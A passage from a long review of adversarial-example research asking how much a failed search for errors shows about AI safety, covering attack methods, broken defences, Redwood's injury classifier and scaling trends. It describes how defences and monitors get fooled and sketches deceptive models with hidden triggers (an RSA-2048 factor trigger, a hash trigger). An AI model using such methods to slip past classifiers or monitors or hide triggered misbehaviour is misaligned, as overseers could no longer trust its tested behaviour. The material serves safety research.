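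The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use predictive features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude that fragile features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden patches, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what each method had learned. With the method that worked worst for fragile features, images containing only those features gave 30.7 percent of the accuracy that normal images gave, while images containing only robust features gave 79.1 percent.

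That weakens the claim that these patterns are as genuine as ears and tails, but it is less reassuring for testers, because a shortcut specific to one training method still passes the tests used with that method. More encouragingly, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained in the same way, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Several AI monitors might therefore fail more independently if their developers trained them differently instead of only varying their designs.

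### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. They used two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network receives a random point from one of the spheres and must identify which sphere it came from. The point's distance from the centre determines the answer, and there are no misleading patterns to learn.

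After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on each was probably below 3 in 10 million. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the sphere found errors. On the inner sphere, they were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The test could have drawn the misclassified points, though it was extremely unlikely to.

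A simpler network shows how this can happen. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the total is below 1. The point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along axis i gives a total of αᵢ, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. The corresponding outer point gives 1.69αᵢ, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie in that range. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it too made no errors in 10 million samples from each sphere, but well over half of its coefficients were wrong.

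The errors in the coefficients cancel out for most points. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1, all of them wrong. The squared coordinates of an inner point add up to 1, and for a random point about half of that comes from each group. Weighted by the coefficients, they total about 0.8, which is below the cutoff of 1, while a random outer point gets about 1.35. An inner point is misclassified only if more than five sixths of its squared length lies in the 1.1 group. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so random testing would practically never find such a point. Someone who knows the coefficients can reach one by moving a typical inner point 0.36, about a quarter of the usual distance between two random inner points.

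Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this problem. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. If real data behaved like this, a failure rate too small for any test to measure would still leave a failure close to almost every input.

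This probably doesn't quite hold for photographs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for classes that take up enough of the space, but natural images occupy a tiny, structured part of it. Gilmer and colleagues checked their theory on handwritten digits. A network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, but they could construct a hypothetical set of errors, covering 1 percent of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59, so geometry alone did not force the network's errors to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone likely does not explain practical adversarial examples.

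Geometry may also contribute. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that when data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, many directions lead off the surface. A classifier can separate the data well and still misclassify nearby points off the surface, because its training data included none.

### Too little data or too small a network

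The spheres also support a more hopeful explanation, that at least some of the failures came from the combination of method and data rather than from the problem itself. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the simpler network an unlimited supply of fresh points instead of a million, it learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method, which uses the distances between points, would get a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data.

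*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Christiano, who is optimistic about large, adversarially trained networks for a similar reason. A network probably has to be larger to classify every altered version of an image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. On this view, we should expect a network that is only large enough for the easier task to have adversarial examples.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that adversarial training around individual data points can require a very large number of them. Giving a network enough capacity to represent a perfect solution may not be enough either, because training for average-case performance can move it away from that solution. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Its average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples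 again.

### Features that share neurons

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for a cause inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in that space. A network with more concepts than dimensions cannot make all the directions perpendicular, so they overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading of concept j is

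aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other concepts i

Ordinary inputs contain few concepts at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated concepts that all push the reading the same way. These small effects add up as they did in the ten-input linear model, with concepts in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, gave a toy network 20 dimensions in which to represent 100 features. The more features it represented in superposition, meaning that they shared dimensions, the more vulnerable it became, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They could not vary superposition directly in a real image classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier with as many dimensions as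 classes, and all 1,000 of their attacks on it failed.

Their results on photographs were more mixed. When they forced an image classifier to represent ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded, so there must have been another cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the evidence from deep networks is correlational.

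If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, premise 2 probably extends to language models, which also represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network could then become robust only by giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes the most direct link to alignment. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times to sample the images the network would call a cat. For an ordinary network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, samples from the more robust ones varied in fewer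 dimensions, but even those from the most robust varied in about 250. The researchers suggest that getting a system to behave well across all possible images and text may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

The gap is striking, but it may partly result from the sensitivity to small changes that it is meant to explain. If a small change makes the network confident, each sample stays close to the noise it started from, and noise varies in every dimension. The evidence is stronger that robustness has not brought networks close to human categories. Only a few classes, such as horses and dogs, produced samples that a person could recognise, and only in the most robust networks.

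### Small changes that fool people

Human vision is the standard in all these explanations, and people seem immune to the changes that fool ordinary networks. But nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so perhaps nobody had searched properly for changes that fool people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used image classifiers as a substitute for the brain. They altered pictures slightly to fool the classifiers and showed the pictures to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each. After each picture, the viewer chose one of nine animal categories.

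The changes had a Euclidean size of up to 30, while two typical photographs in the collection are about 130 apart. Random changes up to that size do not affect what people see, and changes built against an ordinary network had almost no effect. But with changes of size 30 built against an adversarially trained network, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues designed changes to make people see a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. In follow-up experiments, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

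So human judgement can also withstand random changes to a picture but be altered by changes found through a search. People needed roughly twice as large a change as the adversarially trained networks for the same effect. The experiment does not show whether such a small change exists for every picture, or how people would answer if they could study the picture for a minute or choose "none of these".

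These pictures also may not count as adversarial examples. A change of size 30 alters each colour value by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly ten times the change that fooled AlexNet. If most viewers now see a cat, the picture is arguably of a cat. On that reading, the experiment shows less about human error than about how closely an adversarially trained network's categories can match human ones.

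Weaker evidence suggests that people have something in common even with ordinary networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. Their guesses were well above chance on most of the images.

### Whether the fault looks curable

Large vision models have also become more like people in relying on shape more than texture to recognize objects. One test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Earlier classifiers tended to rely on texture. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes figures of 96 percent reliance on shape for humans and 87 percent for ViT-22B, which has 22 billion parameters. Commenters disagreed about whether size alone had caused the change or developers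 had been aiming for it. One found the trend encouraging but still expected such models to have adversarial examples, though less strange-looking ones. The test measures what a model usually relies on and does not search for the inputs on which it performs worst.

Davis, who wrote the essay and claims no expertise, sees the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that the problem can be fixed. If adversarial training can bring a network's categories so close to ours that attacks on the network also work on people, hidden failures may not rule out learning from data as an approach. Davis thinks that fragile features and high-dimensional geometry explain most of the phenomenon, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could solve it.

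One commenter on Davis's essay objected to adversarial training as a cure because it needs a defined set of attacks and the correct label for every attacked input. Image classification supplies both, because developers assume that any picture within a small distance of a picture of a dog still shows a dog. But if the task is to judge how good a situation is, and the "attacker" is a very capable AI searching for situations that score well, there is no obvious limit on what the AI may change and no distance within which every situation is equally good. Asking people to judge each new situation would be slow, and their judgements might have adversarial examples of their own. The experiment with human viewers supports this last concern, because it suggests that a search can also find inputs that mislead the people supplying the labels.

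Another commenter doubted that the categories we care about have neat boundaries, since a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds. Davis replied that whether a plan would be profitable is still a definite fact, and that failing to learn it would be a limitation of the tools. That seems right for profit, which we can eventually measure, but less clearly right for human values, because people may disagree about the label even after seeing the outcome.

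The objection applies much less to narrow rules, such as never giving out dangerous instructions, where the right answer does not depend on the prompt. Full alignment also covers situations for which nobody has written down the right answer, and success with photographs is much weaker evidence that adversarial training would work in those situations.

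## What a failed search for errors is worth

Testers can search for hidden failures that ordinary tests may miss. They can pay people to attack the system or write a program that attacks it, fix the failures they find, and repeat until the attacks stop working. According to premise 3, a search that finds nothing still doesn't show that no failures remain. The logic is hard to dispute, but how much it should worry anyone depends on how often careful searches miss failures.

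A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that none exist if it was likely to find any that did. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a certain kind of failure, and runs a search that would find it nine times in ten. If the search finds nothing, the probability drops to 9 percent. If the search would have found the failure only one time in five, the probability drops only to 44 percent, and the tester has learned very little. But testers can't tell from an empty search how likely it was to find a failure. The longest record of people estimating that likelihood and later learning how wrong they were comes from work on image classifiers.

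### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. They asked for parameters that make it small even after an attacker has changed each image x in the worst way the threat model allows:

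minimise over θ: E[ max over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ], with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The maximisation inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimisation outside represents the training. If the loss were small for every allowed change to an image, no attack within the threat model could fool the network on that image, even one not yet invented.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeating the fast gradient sign step. Their search starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it moves every pixel a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

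xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the pulling back, or projection, and the method is called projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, ε was 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range.

The guarantee now depends on how good the search is. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were similar, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist. By the rule of three, finding no outlier in 100,000 restarts suggests that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. Such a point could still exist, because this figure only limits how easily this search finds one.

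Their network classified 87.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly. A single gradient step cut that to 56.1 percent, seven steps to 50.0 percent and twenty steps to 45.8 percent, so each longer search found failures the shorter one had missed. The last figure has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of four attacks on every entry, lists a network from the same paper at 44.04 percent. A failed search can therefore be quite informative when the search is strong and the people running it are trying to find errors.

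Training against a weak search is much less useful. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on large single-step attacks, the networks learned to handle those particular attacks but had no resistance to the multi-step search.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Most other defences have fared worse. Researchers who propose a defence normally attack it themselves and report how often the attack fails. Other researchers then try an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the result as a cycle that has lasted over a decade. Early in that cycle, Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

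*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR (a leading machine-learning conference) that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Suppose, for example, that a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Its output then changes in jumps, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient search has no direction to follow, so it finds no errors, even though misclassified images are as close to the original image as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead follow the gradient computed as if the rounding weren't there.

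Researchers later began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, each of which had been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be carefully tuned to its target. If they are right, passing a fixed set of attacks will always be weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

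The thirteen defences don't give a failure rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different strategies. The nine from 2018 come closer, because they were all the defences of their kind at one conference. In seven of the nine cases, a better search found errors that the original search had missed, even though the original had satisfied both authors and reviewers. The sample is small and from an early year, and the authors had an interest in their own attacks failing, but a company testing a product it wants to release has the same interest.

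In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how small the oversight can be. He tested a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, but when Carlini ran the attack supplied with the defence, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100 percent. An attack that raises accuracy is probably changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

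Carlini was troubled because image classifiers ought to be the easy case. Anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can attack it the same way, whereas people have to find the bugs in compiled software one at a time. Carlini could judge an image defence in about two days but doubted that anyone could do so for a language model, because there is no agreed formula for harm. He allowed that language models may be easier to defend, since text gives an attacker far fewer options than pixels do, but it may be harder to tell whether a defence works. On this view, failing to find errors in a language model is weaker evidence of safety than failing to find them in an image classifier. Researchers who re-examined published defences for language models in 2025 found much the same pattern of confident claims and successful attacks.

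### The benchmark after 2020

Carlini also showed a graph of the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The trend in 2020 pointed to about 90 percent by 2024, but progress then slowed sharply. RobustBench's best entry from October 2020 scores 65.87 percent. In April 2026 the top entry scored 73.71 percent, and it came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97 percent for a network that the April leaderboard doesn't include. Accuracy has not quite plateaued, but an improvement of roughly nine points since 2020 is small for such a heavily studied problem.

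The top listed network gets 93.68 percent of unaltered images right, so an attacker can spoil about a fifth of its correct answers. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ten most robust networks on this benchmark score, on average, nearly six percentage points lower on those images than the best ordinary classifier.

A perfect score is not a sensible target, because people would score only about 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that fooled their network, and estimated from the results that about 10 percent of all attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The best networks therefore trail people by about 15 points, although they fall about 25 points short of a perfect score.

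The leaderboard also records what its own standard attacks missed. One defence, published in 2021, added a component to an existing network and appeared to raise its score from 66.56 percent to 71.28. The new version scored only 64.20 percent on adversarial examples made for the original network, so the component had probably made the network slightly easier to fool while making this harder for the usual search to detect. A 2024 entry fell from 75.28 to 73.10 percent under a tailored attack and lost first place. These errors are much smaller than Carlini's drop from 92 percent to 5, which suggests that searches for this one kind of failure have become fairly reliable after years of practice. Researchers have had less practice searching in other domains. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that game-playing programs of superhuman strength, including Go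 programs, turned out to be highly vulnerable too.

### Redwood's injury filter

The experiment closest to the alignment problem came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues wanted a system that would never do one particular bad thing, whatever its input. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. They defined a "catastrophe" as a fourth sentence in which a character suffered a new injury. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability of an injury and blocked the sentence if that probability was too high.

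They trained a classifier on stories labelled by contractors, then put it through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to produce thousands more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

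Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so training had probably left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones.

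The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new story snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both classifiers could be this strict because the filter could reject more than half of the proposed sentences without readers noticing any loss of quality. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability.

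After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a peaceful garden scene followed by a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through. The team later admitted, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that it had fallen well short of its aim, and regretted that its first announcement had given a misleading impression of success.

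It also explained why the search had missed such a blatant injury. Contractors earned credit for any injury that fooled the classifier, and borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before, were the easiest to write. The classifier therefore saw few blatant injuries during adversarial training. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning these particular attackers' style. If so, even the doubled attack times overstate how much safer the classifier had become.

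Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training is hopeless. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and the team retrained it only once during the last round of attacks. Many of its misses came from poor text comprehension rather than from pursuing a bad goal. But the experiment illustrates how a search can be long, expensive and conscientious and still cover mainly the failures that the searchers were inclined to look for.

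### Why search falls behind

Paul Christiano, who first proposed the Redwood project, had given a general reason in 2018 to expect this sort of result. However hard testers search, they will probably miss some failures. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so it will turn up failures that the testers never reached.

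A tester who searches for a year finds 24 failures, the last of them after about 194 days. The next isn't due until day 389. After fixing all 24 and then seeing nothing for five months, the tester might well conclude that no failures remained. If a million copies then run for a year, and ordinary use uncovers failures as quickly as the search did, users will find about 20 more, since a million is about 2²⁰.

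The doubling rule is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true rate for a large model. Assuming that ordinary use finds failures as quickly as directed search is also too pessimistic. In Redwood's data, the original classifier missed an injury in about one of every 50,000 random snippets. A person reading one snippet every ten seconds would take around 140 hours to find a miss, while contractors with the tool could construct one in 13 minutes, which is very roughly 600 times faster. If directed search is a thousand times as efficient as use, Christiano's million copies find 10 further failures instead of 20, and if it is a million times as efficient, they find none.

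### What an adversary cannot do

In the same talk, Carlini used that last case to make a more reassuring argument. If an adversary trying to cause a failure can't, then chance alone is unlikely to cause one either, because the adversary could have tried anything that might happen by chance. Someone worried only about accidents can therefore learn a lot from a determined attack that fails, even if no one will ever attack the deployed system.

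The argument holds if the adversary can produce every input that might occur in deployment, can recognise a failure, and covers those inputs at least as thoroughly as deployment will. Most of the image research fails the first condition, and so isn't evidence about general safety, because an attacker who may only adjust pixels slightly never tries fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar animal. Redwood's experiment is relevant partly because its attackers could write anything they liked.

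The third condition fails when nothing guides the search toward an error. The Redwood paper, in a passage quoted by AXRP, describes a model that misbehaves whenever the hash of its input starts with 80 zeros. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. The trigger was meant to be too rare for brute-force search to find but common enough to occur in a large deployment. With 80 zeros it is far too rare to occur in deployment, since at a billion uses a day it would come up about once in three trillion years. With 40 zeros it would come up about once in three years. Ten million tests would still almost certainly miss it, and no input is "nearly" a trigger, so a clever search does no better than random guessing. The adversary's failure would then mean very little, unless the adversary had learned about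 the trigger in some other way.

Carlini's argument also doesn't work in reverse, because an adversary's success doesn't show that an error is likely to occur by chance. With the two spheres, a search found errors that random sampling would almost never have found. Carlini's own example was a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled guacamole after an attack, and he said this was not a real threat. Determined attacks on current systems usually succeed, so we often have no failed attack to use as evidence that accidents are unlikely, and we can't infer from the successes alone how likely an accident is.

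### Proof in a small region

A proof that no failure exists would remove any doubt about whether the search missed one. Exact verification of large networks is too slow to be practical, but a method called randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The new classifier labels a picture by making many copies, adding random noise to each, running the original network on all of them and returning the most common answer.

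Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". If an attacker shifts the picture by d, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by d as well. For a small shift the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of cats can't fall far. At worst it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and ‖d‖ is the Euclidean size of the shift. "Cat" remains the commonest answer while this is above one half, which means as long as

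‖d‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, then no change smaller than 0.58 can alter the answer, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and 0.25 × 2.33 is about 0.58. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds against every attack below that size.

The certified region is small, though. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who may change each one by 8/255 can make a change of Euclidean size 1.74, three times the certified distance. More sampling doesn't help much. If all of 100,000 noisy copies were classified as cats, the rule of three would put p at about 0.99997 or higher, and the certified distance would grow only to 1.0. Adding more noise extends the distance but makes the picture harder to recognise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified distances are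 typically smaller than the changes an attacker can make without people seeing them, and that the method takes a lot of computation. Attackers have also fooled certified classifiers, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes. If the proof is sound, they must have used changes larger than it covers.

In rare cases, proofs can also show how much a search could have missed. RobustBench includes one network, trained by a different certified method, that classifies 32.64 percent of the test images correctly after the standard attacks. Proofs show that no allowed change can cause an error on 32.24 percent of the images, so the attacks missed failures on at most 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the search was thorough, but the network's training made it unusually easy to verify, and it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.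 The same attacks may miss more on other networks.

The certificate is useful only because nearby pictures should get the same label. Nobody has a comparable specification of what an aligned system should do, which is arguably a bigger problem for alignment than the size of the region. Christiano thought this looked at first like a fatal objection to verification, but he suggested some ways around it. One was to treat a slow but trusted model of human judgement as the specification, and then prove that a faster system always agrees with it. Somebody would still have to show that the slow model was trustworthy.

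### Searching over descriptions

Testers can also miss a failure because they can describe the input that would trigger it but can't produce it. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger takes an example from Christiano in which a deceptive model could behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody had published the factors at the time of writing. No tester could trigger the bad behaviour without first factoring the number, but someone might well publish the factors after the model's release. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, such as a news report from a later year.

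Hubinger's proposal, which builds on Christiano's, is to let the adversary search over descriptions of inputs. Instead of producing the factors, the adversary could offer "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

P(an input fitting the description occurs in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input)

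If the factors have a 1 percent chance of appearing and the model would almost certainly misbehave on seeing them, the risk is about 1 percent, and training penalises the model accordingly. "Unacceptable" is meant to be narrower than "wrong". Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable, which should make the standard easier to meet. Descriptions also need some restriction, because almost any model would fail on "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". The probability assigned to a situation appearing therefore has to be low when the situation is very unlikely to arise.

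The second probability is much harder to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write down and has to work out what the model would do from its internals. Certification would then no longer rest on behaviour alone. It would be only as good as the tools for reading those internals, which would have to work on a model that might be trying to mislead the overseer. Hubinger also wants the overseer to be a strengthened version of the model itself, so that it knows whatever the model knows. A model that had already learned to deceive would then be helping to judge itself, and Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that people have more reason to trust.

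## Whether larger and better defended models have fewer hidden failures

Redwood's injury filter was a small model, and the classifiers of 2013 were smaller still. Someone who works with the latest models could accept that these systems had hidden failures and still argue that progress is removing them. If that is right, premise 2, that capable systems contain hidden failures too, will gradually stop being true.

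### Two predictions from 2018

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length. Yudkowsky's "weird squiggles" were inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but get a label nobody intended. He predicted that when people began trying to build general AI from machine learning, every competitive way of training on labelled data would leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought no physically possible amount of computing power would remove them on its own. He still supported the research, and would have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars for it if Goodfellow could use the money.

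Christiano replied that adversarial training would probably work if the network had enough capacity and data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The two forecasts are not exact opposites, because Christiano's covers altered images and Yudkowsky's covers anything a powerful intelligence could find. Both are hard to refute. Christiano never said how much capacity is enough, so the failure of any particular network doesn't prove him wrong. A competitive network without squiggles would prove Yudkowsky wrong, but a failed search for squiggles can't show that a network has none. Trends are easier to judge. If Christiano is right, larger networks should benefit more from adversarial training, and the remaining failures should dwindle as networks and datasets grow.

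In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45 percent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could permanently trick an AI into handing over 10 percent more in a trade. FAR.AI was pessimistic even by this low standard, partly because robustness seemed to reduce accuracy so much. A network with one of the best defences of 2022 classified 84 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, an accuracy that undefended networks had reached four years earlier. Several of the main studies since the 2023 paper also come from FAR.AI, so the evidence is less independent than the number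 of papers suggests.

### Size on its own

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether size alone helps language models resist attacks. They used two families of open models, one ranging from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and turned them into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review was positive. Because these tasks have definite answers, it is usually clear whether an attack has worked. For each text that a model classified correctly, they searched for a short addition that would change the model's answer.

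Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no apparent difference. Howe and colleagues also tested whether chat models would keep refusing harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently harder to attack. But those models had already had safety training, so size was not the only factor.

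Attack success rates can hide differences in effort, because a model that fails on the first attempt counts the same as one that fails on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models of one family, that count rose 20-fold for a compute-heavy search but only 2.8-fold for a low-compute attack using ready-made prompts.

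Most of the 20-fold rise probably comes from the extra compute needed for each step, because the larger model has about fourteen times as many parameters and each step of the compute-heavy search runs it many times. The success rates are better evidence that the larger model resists attack. After ten steps, the compute-heavy search had succeeded on 99 percent of the requests with the small model and 73 percent with the large one. For the attack that uses less compute, the figures were 99 and 94 percent, and an attacker would presumably choose that attack.

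The most encouraging figures come from vision. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models and fitted a line to the share of previously correct answers that their attacks spoiled:

share spoiled (%) ≈ 141 − 13.4 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the share by about 13 percentage points, from 34 percent at 100 million parameters to 21 percent at a billion. Larger models are usually trained on more data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, they attributed 12.5 points to size and only 0.5 to a tenfold increase in data. This trend can't continue indefinitely, since the share would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters and fall below zero after that.

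The changes that Zimmerli and colleagues called attacks, however, were mostly fixed or random, such as colour shifts, geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. They did not search for the change that would do most damage to a particular model. The results therefore describe average-case performance under difficult conditions, which matters for a camera in fog but is weak evidence about how models withstand a determined search for failures. They leave to future work whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks. Even on this easier test, people did better than the models. Six volunteers recognised more than 93 percent of the pictures at every level of masking, while the best models recognised about 87 percent at the heaviest level.

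There is also a theoretical argument that size should help. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analysed a very simple one-layer relative of today's language models, which learns a task from N examples in its prompt. If the tasks it meets in use differ from the expected ones by at most ρ, its error rises, apart from a small remainder, by no more than

C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ² / √N

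where m measures the model's capacity, d is the number of inputs, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. When the first term dominates, the shift that the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating ten times the shift takes a hundred times the capacity. But the second term doesn't contain m at all. With a fixed number of examples, extra capacity eventually stops improving the guarantee. The researchers' tests on 21 real models gave only qualitative support, so the theorem mainly makes it plausible that size can help.

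### Size with adversarial training

Christiano's prediction was about large networks that also have adversarial training, and the results for these networks fit it better. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked their classifiers and retrained them on the successful attacks. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and with more rounds it fell below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust, but their training still used more computing power because each round required more.

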